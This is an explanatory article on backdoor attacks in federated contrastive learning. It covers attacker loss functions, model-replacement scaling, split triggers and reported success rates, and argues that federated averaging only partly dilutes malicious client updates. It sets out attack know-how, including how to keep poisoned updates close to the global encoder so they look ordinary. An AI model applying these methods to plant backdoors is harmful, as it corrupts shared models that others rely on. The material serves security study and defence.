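# Why federated averaging gives limited protection against backdoors in federated contrastive learning

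## Federated contrastive learning and backdoors in encoders

Federated contrastive learning trains an image encoder on unlabelled pictures that stay with their owners. An encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the encoder on its own pictures. A central server then averages the copies into one shared encoder, usually with a rule called federated averaging (FedAvg), and sends it back to the clients. The process repeats, and after enough rounds, anyone with a few labelled pictures can build a classifier on top of the shared encoder.

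Suppose two of the ten clients in a training round are malicious and want any classifier later built on the encoder to label every image containing a small patch as a truck. Averaging their two copies of the encoder with the eight honest ones gives only limited protection against this backdoor, even though the honest copies are the majority.

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar case in *EmInspector*. They gave each of 25 clients 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Five of the clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients at random per round, so a typical round included about two malicious ones. After the attack, a classifier on the shared encoder assigned 96.89% of patched test images to the truck class, up from 13.03% before. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, falling from 70.52% to 70.35%.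 Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) conclude in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that FedAvg offers limited defence against backdoors of this kind.

### One training round

At the start of round $t$, the server picks a set $S_t$ of $K$ clients and sends them the parameters $\theta^t$ of the current global encoder. Each client $i$ trains the encoder on its own images for a few passes, which changes the parameters slightly to $\theta_i^t$. The client keeps its images and uploads either $\theta_i^t$ or, equivalently, the update $\delta_i^t = \theta_i^t - \theta^t$.

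Then the server combines the uploads. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BAGEL*, an early study of backdoors in this setting, give every client the same weight:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i\in S_t}\delta_i^t$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size that the server applies. With $\eta = 1$ the new encoder is the plain mean of the $K$ uploaded encoders. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who introduced FedAvg, weight the clients by the size of their datasets instead. If client $i$ holds $n_i$ images, the rule becomes

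$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{i\in S_t} p_i\,\theta_i^t, \qquad p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j\in S_t} n_j}$$

The weights $p_i$ sum to one, so this equals $\theta^t + \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i^t$, and the two formulas agree (for $\eta = 1$) whenever all clients hold the same amount of data. Clients held equal amounts in Qian and colleagues' experiment, so each malicious client in a round had a weight of one tenth. Neither formula has a term for an update's effect on the encoder, so both average malicious updates in the same way as honest ones.

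Averaging neural networks doesn't obviously produce a working network, so McMahan and colleagues tested it with pairs of small digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. The average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it was useless when they had started from different random ones. FedAvg gives all clients the same starting parameters in every round, which is why we can expect their average to be a usable encoder.

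McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging (FedAvg) to reduce communication, because phones have slow connections. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which clients send a gradient after every step. They recognised corrupted client updates as a practical issue but explicitly left them outside the scope of their work. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *HPE*, still describe FedAvg as the dominant aggregation rule in federated self-supervised learning, the family of label-free methods that includes contrastive learning.

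McMahan and colleagues planned for clients whose data differ. Let $F_i(\theta)$ be the average loss on client $i$'s examples and $f(\theta)$ the average loss on all clients' examples. If the examples were assigned to clients at random, the expected value of each $F_i$ would be $f$. This is the IID (independent and identically distributed) case. When the data are non-IID, this doesn't hold, and $F_i$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Qian and colleagues produced non-IID data by giving each client only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so one client might train on cats and ships and another on frogs and trucks. Updates from honest clients then differ from one another even when there is no attack.

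### The contrastive loss

A client without labels needs a training task built from the images alone. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) proposed one such task, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Qian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use it.

The client takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered versions, or views, of each, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. That gives $2N$ views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. Each view $x$ goes through the encoder $f$, which outputs the embedding $h = f(x)$, and then through a small extra network $g$, the projector, which outputs $z = g(h)$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

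$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where

- $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the projector's outputs for the two views of one image, and $z_k$ runs over the outputs for all views in the batch;
- $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v/(\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones;
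- $\mathbb{1}_{[k\neq i]}$ is 1 when $k \neq i$ and 0 otherwise, so a view never competes with itself;
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive constant.

The client averages this loss over all positive pairs in the batch, counting each pair in both orders, and adjusts $f$ and $g$ to lower the average. Chen and colleagues call the loss NT-Xent, but the federated papers mostly call it InfoNCE, after the general form.

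The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of picking the right partner for view $i$ out of the $2N-1$ other views, if the odds follow the similarities. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would have a loss of $\log(2N-1)$, about 6.2 for a batch of 256 images. The loss falls as the embeddings of partners move closer together and those of other views move further away. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. If the true partner has similarity 0.9 and another view has similarity 0.5, the partner's term is about 1.5 times as large as the other's at $\tau = 1$ and about 55 times as large at $\tau = 0.1$.

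A network can lower the contrastive loss by using any feature that two views of a picture share and other pictures lack, whether or not the feature is meaningful. Chen and colleagues found that most crops of a picture have similar colours, so a network could probably match them by colour histogram without learning anything about the objects in them. Colour distortion removes that shortcut, but an attacker's patch could provide another.

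### From encoder to classifier

After training, the developers discard the projector and freeze the encoder's parameters. Someone with a labelled dataset then computes each picture's embedding and trains a classifier $c$ on the embeddings. This second stage, the downstream task, can be very simple. Chen and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of a SimCLR encoder and got 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. This matched the accuracy of a standard network trained with labels throughout.

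The classifier's prediction for a picture $x$ is $c(f(x))$, so it depends on the picture only through the embedding $f(x)$. If two pictures have the same embedding, every classifier on this encoder puts them in the same class, however carefully its builder chose the labelled data. If the embeddings are close but not identical, most classifiers will still put the two pictures in the same class.

### Backdoors with and without labels

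A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker installs in a model during training. The model works normally unless an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes the model predict a class the attacker chose, called the target class.

Two numbers describe the outcome of a backdoor attack: clean accuracy, which is the downstream classifier's accuracy on images without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. The success rate means little without a baseline from a clean encoder. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) planted a backdoor in a self-supervised image encoder before anyone had tried it in a federated one. In *BadEncoder*, they reported a baseline of 37.53% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. Their target class was one, the most common digit in the set, so a clean classifier gives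 that answer often. The backdoor raised the rate to 99.14%. On traffic signs, where the target class was rarer, the rate rose from 2.79% to 98.64%.

In supervised learning, an attacker can install a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a patch, to training images and giving them the target label, such as "truck", so that the model learns to associate the two. An encoder trained without labels has no "truck" output, so the attacker has to tie the trigger to a region of embedding space instead. The attacker trains the encoder to move the embeddings of triggered images towards that of a reference image, an ordinary picture from the target class, and the downstream classifier later supplies the label. The ResNet-18 encoder in most of Qian and colleagues' experiments has a 512-dimensional embedding space, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier has ten outputs.

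This indirect attack can fail. Jia and colleagues reached a success rate of 99.73% with one photograph of a truck as the reference image, but only 11.64% and 0.23% with two other truck photographs, each used alone. The attack works only if the later classifier classifies the reference image as a truck, and the attacker plays no part in training that classifier.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, compared supervised and contrastive backdoors. They put trigger patches on 1% of the training images and trained some models with labels and others with contrastive methods. In the supervised models, the loss dropped much faster on triggered images than on clean ones, in some runs to zero within a few epochs. The network had learnt the patch as a separate, easy task. The triggered images also formed a cluster separate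 from the real members of the target class in embedding space, even though both carried the same label.

The contrastive models behaved differently on both counts. The loss on triggered and clean images fell at about the same pace, and the embeddings of triggered images mixed with those of the target class. Li and colleagues measured this mixing by counting how many of the nearest neighbours of clean target-class images were triggered images. In one configuration, which used the contrastive method MoCo on CIFAR-100, around 31% of the neighbours were triggered images, and about the same share were clean target-class images.

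They attribute the mixing to what the network must learn from a triggered image. The trigger connects triggered images to one another, but only their ordinary content connects them to the target class, so the network must learn both together. An experiment that varied the trigger's strength supports this. As the trigger got stronger, the supervised attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. The contrastive attack's success rate also reached 100% but then dropped quickly, because the trigger had begun to overwhelm the content.

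Because of this difference, defences that work well on supervised models fail on contrastive ones. One such defence sets aside training images whose loss falls suspiciously fast. Setting aside the most suspicious 1% caught 92.8% of the triggered images in supervised training but 2.4% in contrastive training. Another defence prunes neurons that are inactive on clean images. This removed the backdoor from supervised models with a tolerable loss of accuracy. In contrastive models, clean accuracy and attack success fell together, and removing the backdoor required pruning nearly all the neurons.

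Li and colleagues worked with a single central dataset and an attacker who could only alter images. Their result about the speed of learning doesn't directly apply to federated systems, where a malicious client can choose its own training loss. Their result about the mixing of embeddings is more likely to apply, because such a client can train for that mixing directly.

The other consequence of putting the backdoor in the encoder is that one attack can reach many classifiers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments three of the ten clients in each attacked round were malicious, and all three pursued the same three targets at once, one in each of three downstream tasks. The clients' own training images came from a fourth dataset, STL-10. With non-IID data, the final encoder gave these results:

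| Downstream task | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Success rate, no attack | Success rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.54% | 57.14% | 35.57% | 74.82% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.68% | 76.70% | 11.42% | 88.95% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 88.63% | 87.04% | 19.48% | 95.13% |

The attack lowered house-number accuracy by more than four points, which someone with a clean encoder for comparison might notice. Qian and colleagues also moved encoders between datasets but saw no such drop. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the clean encoder's or rose, while attack success rates ranged from 81.66% to 99.97%.

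### What the attacker controls

The federated studies share most of their assumptions about the attacker. They assume that malicious clients are a minority. Qian and colleagues set the limit at half of all clients and consider a system beyond that point worthless. A malicious client has full control over its own machine, so it can change its images, replace the loss function, or train for longer. It knows the architecture, receives the global encoder like every other participant, and can coordinate with other malicious clients. It also has at least one reference image of the target class, which is easy to find online.

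The attacker cannot alter the server's aggregation rule, interfere with the training of benign clients (those that follow the protocol) or take part in building downstream classifiers. Qian and colleagues further assume that malicious clients know neither the benign clients' encoders nor the server's aggregation rule. Jia and colleagues' attacker had much more control, as a provider or republisher who held the whole encoder and could give victims the backdoored version directly. A malicious client supplies only one of several uploads, so its backdoor must still work after the server averages them.

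Kuniyilh and Machacy describe the attacker in *BAGEL* as weak to moderate. Huang and colleagues themselves call it strong, which is fairer because the attacker has complete control over local training. FedAvg's performance depends heavily on the attacker's strength. In a data-level attack, the attacker can only alter some of the clients' training images, and the clients then train on them as the protocol prescribes. Qian and colleagues also tried this and found that it had minimal effect, which they attribute partly to the random augmentations and partly to the averaging itself. FedAvg may well give some protection against that weaker attacker. The success rates above 95% come from model-level attacks, in which the attacker also controls how the malicious clients train.

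## How a backdoor enters one client's update

A malicious client that controls its own training can replace the contrastive loss with a loss it chooses and upload the resulting update as usual. Huang and colleagues adapted their loss from BadEncoder, an attack that Jia and colleagues designed for someone with a finished encoder. In the federated version, the client uses the global encoder it receives at the start of the round in place of the finished one.

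### The attacker's loss

The loss combines three demands on the malicious client's encoder:

- an image with the trigger should have the same embedding as the reference image;
- the reference image should keep the embedding that the global encoder gives it;
- images without the trigger should also keep the embeddings that the global encoder gives them.

Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters that the malicious client is training, $\theta^t$ those of the global encoder it received, $D$ the client's own images and $r$ the reference image. Write $x \oplus e$ for the image $x$ with the trigger $e$ added. For one target and one reference image, the three demands become

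$$L_{\text{trigger}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x\oplus e;\tilde\theta),\,f(r;\tilde\theta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{ref}} = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(r;\tilde\theta),\,f(r;\theta^t)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{clean}} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x;\tilde\theta),\,f(x;\theta^t)\big)$$

and the client minimises their weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{trigger}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{clean}}$$

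As before, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, so each term lies between −1 and 1 and is lowest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

When local training begins, $\tilde\theta$ equals $\theta^t$, so the reference term and the clean-image term are at their minimum of −1 and their gradients are zero. The first training step therefore comes entirely from the trigger term. In later steps, the other two terms counteract changes to the embeddings of the reference image and clean images. The resulting update changes the embeddings of triggered images a lot and those of other images as little as possible.

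The trigger term would not be enough by itself, because an encoder could satisfy it perfectly by giving every image the same embedding, which would make the encoder useless. The encoder could also satisfy it by moving the reference image's embedding towards those of the triggered images, and a later classifier might then no longer recognise the reference image as a truck.

Jia and colleagues tested how much each term matters by leaving out one term at a time. They attacked an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and built a classifier on it for STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. A classifier built on the clean encoder had an accuracy of 76.14% and assigned 10.38% of triggered images to the target class.

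| Term left out | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Trigger term | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Reference term | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Clean-image term | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Removing the clean-image term made the attack fail as completely as removing the trigger term did. Jia and colleagues explain that the damaged encoder led the classifier to misclassify the reference image itself, so imitating that image no longer helped. An attacker therefore needs the clean-image term even if nobody is looking for an attack.

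The same term also makes the update look ordinary. The server doesn't know the trigger, so it can only test the uploaded encoder on images without it, and the malicious client has trained its encoder to agree with the global one on those images. A benign client's contrastive loss has no such term, so a benign encoder can drift further from the global encoder than a malicious one does.

According to Qian and colleagues, this attack also changes the encoder's parameters only very slightly. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it constrains embeddings, and quite different parameters can produce similar embeddings. But the client starts from the global encoder, and most of the loss penalizes moving away from it.

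The trigger term and the clean-image term can conflict, because a triggered image and its clean original share most of their pixels but need very different embeddings. Jia and colleagues' trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on a 32 × 32 image, which leaves about nine tenths of the pixels unchanged. They found that the attack success rate began to fall once the clean-image weight rose above about 1. In their federated system, Qian and colleagues used the same three terms, with a single weight for the trigger and reference terms, and varied the ratio of that weight to the clean-image weight from 5:1 to 1:5. This had little effect on the attack success rate, which stayed between 96.89% and 99.36%.

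The attacker averages the trigger and clean-image terms over its own images, and the attack depends on how well those images represent the other clients' images. Huang and colleagues gave the benign clients CIFAR-10 and the malicious clients other data. On the CIFAR-10 task, the attack's success rate was 46.73% when the malicious clients trained on animal photographs from Google and 92.17% when they trained on ImageNet32, a collection of over a million small images. They suggest that such a large collection is more likely to contain images like those of the benign clients. The difference was smaller on traffic signs, where the success rates were 87.57% and 95.04%, respectively. An attacker therefore doesn't need the benign clients' data, but its attack may succeed much less often if its own images are too narrow in range.

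### Attacks that only alter images

A data-level attacker can't write a loss like this one, so they must get a similar result from the ordinary contrastive loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can work when all the training data are in one place. The attacker adds a patch to a small fraction of the unlabelled images, and the outcome depends on where the random crops fall.

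Suppose the attacker puts a patch on a photograph of a truck. If one crop contains the patch and the other contains the truck without the patch, the contrastive loss pulls their representations together, which links the patch to trucks. If both crops contain the patch, the network can match them by the patch alone and needn't learn anything about trucks. If neither crop contains it, the network learns nothing about the patch.

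If each crop independently contains the patch with probability $p$, exactly one of the two contains it with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So at most half of the crop pairs can be useful, and the actual share is lower because the crop without the patch must also show enough of the truck.

This dependence on the crops is one reason Qian and colleagues' data-level attack had so little effect, even though they put the trigger on all the truck images in CIFAR-10. They add a second condition, that the trigger must differ from the content of the other classes. Even when both conditions hold, the link between trigger and class is weak in each client's encoder and varies randomly between clients, so averaging can easily remove it. But the three-term loss gives all malicious clients with the same target and reference image a common direction, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

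### Data-level and model-level attacks compared

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*BADFSS*, 2024) ran both types of attack in one federated system with five clients, one of them malicious. The attacker poisoned 1% of the images. The clients trained an encoder with MoCo for 100 rounds, and the researchers then trained a classifier on it using 10% of the dataset's labels.

Three of the attacks were data-level: BASSL (Zhang and colleagues' name for the attack by Saha and colleagues) and the later PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder. CorruptEncoder constructed its poisoned images so that the trigger would be more likely to appear in only one view. BadEncoder represented the existing model-level attacks.

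Zhang and colleagues' own attack, BADFSS, is also model-level and has two stages. In the first, the malicious client labels some of its images by class and trains with a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images of a class as positive pairs. Because the target-class images carry the trigger, the encoder learns the trigger as a feature of that class. The client also controls the random crops, so it can ensure that the trigger appears in only one view, whereas a data-level attacker has to leave this to chance. The second stage, attention alignment, has the same purpose as the clean-image term but applies inside the network. It trains the layers of the malicious encoder to respond to the same regions of clean images as the layers of the global encoder.

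The attack success rates were as follows:

| Attack | Type | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASSL | data-level | 31.51% | 35.05% | 29.28% | 31.57% |
| PoisonedEncoder | data-level | 42.37% | 38.64% | 34.12% | 37.92% |
| CorruptEncoder | data-level | 49.23% | 50.15% | 42.31% | 41.79% |
| BadEncoder | model-level | 60.35% | 67.94% | 55.36% | 61.28% |
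| BADFSS | model-level | 96.05% | 90.35% | 90.91% | 85.13% |

The attacks rank in the same order on all four datasets, which is good evidence that control over training helps the attacker. But the data-level attacks did better here than Qian and colleagues' phrase "minimal effects" suggests. A classifier on a clean encoder should assign only about 1% of triggered images to any one class of CIFAR-100, so 29% indicates a real but unreliable backdoor. The two groups used different contrastive methods and different numbers of clients, and it's unclear which difference matters. FedAvg seems to weaken data-level attacks without reliably stopping them.

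BadEncoder's 60.35% is also puzzlingly low compared with the 96.89% that Qian and colleagues reached on the same dataset, with nearly the same loss and the same share of malicious clients (one in five). However, their attackers put the trigger on every image they held and began when the global encoder was almost fully trained.

Zhang and colleagues attribute BadEncoder's lower success rate to a mismatch between the malicious encoder and the global one. To test this, they ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 with and without attention alignment. Removing it lowered BADFSS's success rate from 96.05% to 78.12%. Adding it raised BadEncoder's from 60.35% to 78.91% and CorruptEncoder's from 49.23% to 77.15%, though CorruptEncoder then no longer counts as a data-level attack. Clean accuracy was also higher with alignment in every case.

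FedAvg weights each client only by how much data it reports, so their interpretation that alignment increases the malicious encoder's weight in the average can't be literally true. Alignment more likely helps because averaging preserves more of what a network has learnt when the networks are compatible, as McMahan and colleagues found with pairs of digit classifiers. If so, a backdoor survives FedAvg better when its encoder is close to the global one, which gives an attacker a reason to stay close even when the server doesn't check updates.

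The 96% for BADFSS probably overstates its advantage over other attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder and the classifier on the same dataset and gave their attacker some class labels. Wang and colleagues later repeated the comparison with different datasets for the two stages, training encoders on STL-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100. BADFSS reached only 47% to 74% and did worse than BadEncoder in all six tests. In the same tests, Qian and colleagues' version of the three-term attack reached 78% to 89%, and two data-level attacks reached 42% to 68%. Both groups were promoting new attacks of their own, so neither had much reason to tune its rivals' attacks carefully. The exact ranking of the model-level attacks is therefore uncertain, but the best of them clearly beat the data-level attacks in both comparisons.

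Attacks designed for labelled training do badly in federated contrastive learning. When Zhang and colleagues tried four of them on CIFAR-10, success rates ranged from 29.54% to 71.28%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.01% without an attack to between 54.79% and 61.54%. Networks trained for such different objectives don't average well, and the drop in accuracy would be easy to notice. *IPBA* (2025), a later attack paper, attributes the poor results to overlap between the embeddings of randomly altered images and those of triggered images, which makes it hard for the encoder to tell the two apart.

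### Shared or separate targets and triggers

Several malicious clients can all pursue the same targets, as in Huang and colleagues' attack on three downstream tasks, or each can pursue its own. Huang and colleagues also tested a separate version, in which each of the three malicious clients pursued only one target: the digit one among house numbers, trucks in CIFAR-10 or the yield sign among traffic signs. (They call the shared version the centralized attack and the separate version the decentralized one, although both take place in a federated system.)

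Separate targets gave higher success rates in all six comparisons. On house numbers, the rate rose from 78.49% to 90.44% with IID data and from 74.82% to 82.76% with non-IID data. On traffic signs, the two versions differed by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

One client with a single target did better than three clients that shared three targets. The trigger term averages over a client's targets, so a client with three targets gives each a third of the weight. Three such clients together push each target about as hard as one client that pursues nothing else, and each has the harder job of fitting three triggers into one encoder. Sharing targets also makes the malicious updates more alike than separate targets would, which matters for any server rule that looks for suspiciously similar clients.

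Qian and colleagues instead kept a single target and varied the trigger. In one version, all malicious clients trained with the same complete trigger. In the other, each trained with its own piece of the trigger, and the attacker put the assembled trigger on the test images. No client in the second version trained on the complete trigger, so the backdoor for it arose only in the averaged encoder.

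With a fifth of the clients malicious, splitting the trigger cost the attacker little:

| Dataset | Shared trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.89% | 95.59% |
| STL-10 | 99.53% | 95.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.25% | 67.92% |

The split version also took more rounds to reach a high success rate, and it barely worked on CIFAR-10 when only a tenth of the clients were malicious. Earlier research on supervised federated learning, however, had found that split triggers worked better and faster than shared ones. Qian and colleagues think the shared trigger did better in their experiments because all the malicious clients reinforce the same pattern, and because that pattern is larger than any single piece, so the encoder picks it up more easily.

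## What averaging does to a malicious update

Suppose two of ten equal clients are malicious and send roughly the same update $\delta_{\text{mal}}$, because they share a target and a reference image. With a step size of 1, FedAvg then moves the global encoder by

$$\theta^{t+1}-\theta^t \approx 0.2\,\delta_{\text{mal}} + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\ \text{benign}}\delta_i^t$$

When two of ten clients are dishonest, averaging moves the encoder by a fifth of the step that the attacker wanted, whatever the other eight clients send. This differs from a majority vote, where the eight honest clients would win and the two dishonest ones would have no effect on the outcome.

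The backdoor depends on how this step changes the embeddings of triggered images. Let $s(\theta)$ be the average similarity between those embeddings and the embedding of the reference image. If the updates are small, then

$$s(\theta^{t+1}) - s(\theta^t) \approx \sum_{i\in S_t} p_i\,\nabla s(\theta^t)^\top\delta_i^t$$

so each client contributes its weight times the change that its own update would cause. The malicious clients have trained to make their contributions positive. The benign clients have never seen a triggered image, so their contributions are by-products of other training, probably small and of either sign. Averaging would stop the backdoor only if the benign contributions were negative and added up to as much as the malicious ones. (The approximation gets worse for large updates, because the embeddings of a deep network aren't linear in its parameters.)

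### Why no choice of fixed weights helps

A server could use other weights than the size of each client's dataset. However, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no set of fixed, non-zero weights can protect it against even one client that sends whatever it likes. They studied training spread over $n$ machines, some of them "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way at all. Each machine $i$ sends the server a vector $V_i$, and the server computes

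$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i, \qquad \lambda_i \neq 0$$

Let $U$ be any vector the attacker wants as the result, and let machine $n$ be the Byzantine one. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

Multiplying this by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other terms gives $F = U$, which completes the proof. FedAvg is the case $\lambda_i = p_i$.

Suppose ten equally weighted clients train an encoder with a single parameter. Nine honest clients each propose raising the parameter by 1, and the attacker wants the averaged update to lower it by 2. The attacker sends −29, which makes the average (9 − 29)/10 = −2.

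In the example, the proof requires the attacker to know the other nine updates exactly and the server to accept a proposal 29 times as large as anyone else's. Blanchard and colleagues do give their attacker full knowledge of the other vectors, but malicious clients in federated contrastive learning normally see only the global encoder. The theorem therefore rules out any worst-case guarantee for averaging, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary backdoor attack will succeed. It also doesn't cover rules whose weights depend on the updates. A server could set $\lambda_n$ to zero, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, but it would first have to identify the Byzantine machine.

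### Model replacement

An attacker can get close to the worst case without knowing the other updates, provided that it waits until late in training. By then the global model has almost converged. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains that every honest client then returns nearly the same model it received, so the benign updates are close to zero and the attacker can ignore them. A malicious client only has to cancel its own weight. Under the equal-weight rule with step size $\eta$ and $K$ clients, it multiplies its update by $K/\eta$, and the server's averaging divides by the same number:

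$$\theta^t + \frac{\eta}{K}\cdot\frac{K}{\eta}\,\delta_{\text{mal}} = \theta^t + \delta_{\text{mal}}$$

The new global encoder is then the malicious client's encoder, apart from small changes from the benign clients. With ten clients, the factor is 10 if $\eta = 1$ and 100 if the server takes smaller steps with $\eta = 0.1$.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) introduced this attack, called model replacement, and tested it on supervised image classification and next-word prediction. A single attacker, selected in a single round, gave the global model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction system with 80,000 participants, an attacker using model replacement needed to control 8 participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, compared with 400 using data poisoning alone.

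Others have had less success with scaling. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports supervised experiments in which scaling by factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy. In federated contrastive learning, Huang and colleagues scaled malicious updates by a factor of 100 and attacked once every 100 rounds. The attack success rate jumped in each attack round, then declined gradually until the next attack. A server can easily counter such large updates by capping the length of every update, and a cap combined with some added noise made Huang and colleagues' scaled attack perform poorly.

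Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered ordinary backdoor attacks ineffective in federated learning, because the server averages the attacker's model with hundreds or thousands of benign ones. They thought an attacker needed something like model replacement. But most of the attacks that reached success rates above 95% in federated contrastive learning didn't scale their updates. Those updates were averaged with far fewer benign ones, and the attacks lasted for many rounds.

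### How the backdoor accumulates

After one round of averaging, the global encoder contains a weak version of the backdoor. The server sends this encoder to all clients in the next round, so the malicious clients can build on the backdoor already in it. Whether the backdoor gets stronger over time depends on how much of it the benign clients remove in each round.

Benign clients' training gives them little reason to remove a backdoor. Each client's contrastive loss is an average over its own images, none of which contain the trigger. If the encoder maps triggered images close to, for example, trucks and leaves all other embeddings unchanged, the benign loss stays the same and its gradient doesn't counteract the change. Some forgetting still happens because the encoder recognises the trigger with the same parameters it uses for ordinary images, and benign training keeps adjusting those parameters.

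A toy model makes the difference between these two forces easier to see. It's only an illustration, and its constants are invented. Let $u$ be the strength of the backdoor in the global encoder, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as the attacker wants). Ten equal clients take part in every round, two of them malicious. Each malicious client proposes to close half of the remaining gap, a change of $0.5(1-u)$. Each benign client weakens the backdoor slightly by accident, a change of $-0.02u$. The server averages the ten proposals:

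$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \frac{2\cdot 0.5\,(1-u_t) - 8\cdot 0.02\,u_t}{10} = 0.1 + 0.884\,u_t$$

Starting from zero, $u$ is 0.10 after one round, 0.19 after two and 0.27 after three. It settles at $u = 1/1.16$, or about 0.86, where the pushes balance. The gap between $u$ and that value shrinks by 11.6% per round, halving in about 6 rounds. If the malicious clients then leave and ten benign ones continue, $u$ falls by 2% per round and halves in about 34 rounds.

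If the benign clients countered the backdoor as strongly as the malicious ones promoted it, with a change of $-0.5u$ each, the backdoor would settle at 0.2, the malicious share of the clients. This is roughly what people have in mind when they expect an honest majority to keep a backdoor weak. In the toy model, benign clients still outnumber malicious ones four to one, but each makes a change 25 times smaller than a malicious client would at the same distance from its target.

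For a malicious share $q$ of the total weight, a malicious pull $a$ and a benign pull $b$, the backdoor settles at

$$u^* = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$ as before, the share matters as follows:

| Malicious share of the weight | Strength at which the backdoor settles | Rounds to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 28 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 6 |
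| 40% | 0.94 | 3 |

The backdoor reaches half strength at a malicious share of just under 4%, and there is no threshold at 50%, where malicious clients become the majority. The ratio of the malicious pull to the benign pull determines how many malicious clients FedAvg can dilute. An attacker can raise this ratio by training more effectively, without adding malicious clients.

This simplified model reduces an encoder with millions of parameters to one number and assumes that averaging acts linearly on that number. Real benign updates vary in direction and strength, and in some rounds they could even strengthen the backdoor. Also, $u$ is not the attack success rate. A classifier labels a triggered image as a truck once its embedding crosses the boundary of the truck region, so a backdoor of moderate strength may already succeed on most images.

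### Success rates with different numbers of attackers

Qian and colleagues ran the best test of how success depends on the number of attackers, because their server drew ten of the 25 clients at random each round. They first trained a clean encoder for several hundred rounds (400 for CIFAR-10), then ran the attack for 30 rounds without scaling the updates. They varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%, and either gave those clients one shared trigger or split a trigger into pieces among them.

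| Malicious clients | CIFAR-10, shared | CIFAR-10, split | STL-10, shared | STL-10, split | CIFAR-100, shared | CIFAR-100, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.49% | 16.59% | 54.16% | 25.45% | 15.97% | 2.16% |
| 20% | 96.89% | 95.59% | 99.53% | 95.69% | 75.25% | 67.92% |
| 30% | 99.80% | 96.32% | 99.98% | 99.58% | 96.48% | 83.05% |
| 40% | 99.98% | 99.93% | 100% | 99.95% | 98.70% | 96.22% |

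Without an attack, the same classifiers put 13.03%, 8.76% and 0.75% of triggered images in the target class on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and CIFAR-100, respectively.

Dilution clearly had an effect when 10% of clients were malicious. The shared trigger worked on about half of the images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and the split trigger did much worse. But doubling the malicious share to 20% removed most of this protection, even though benign clients still outnumbered malicious ones four to one. On CIFAR-100, the shared trigger's success rate rose from 16% to 75%.

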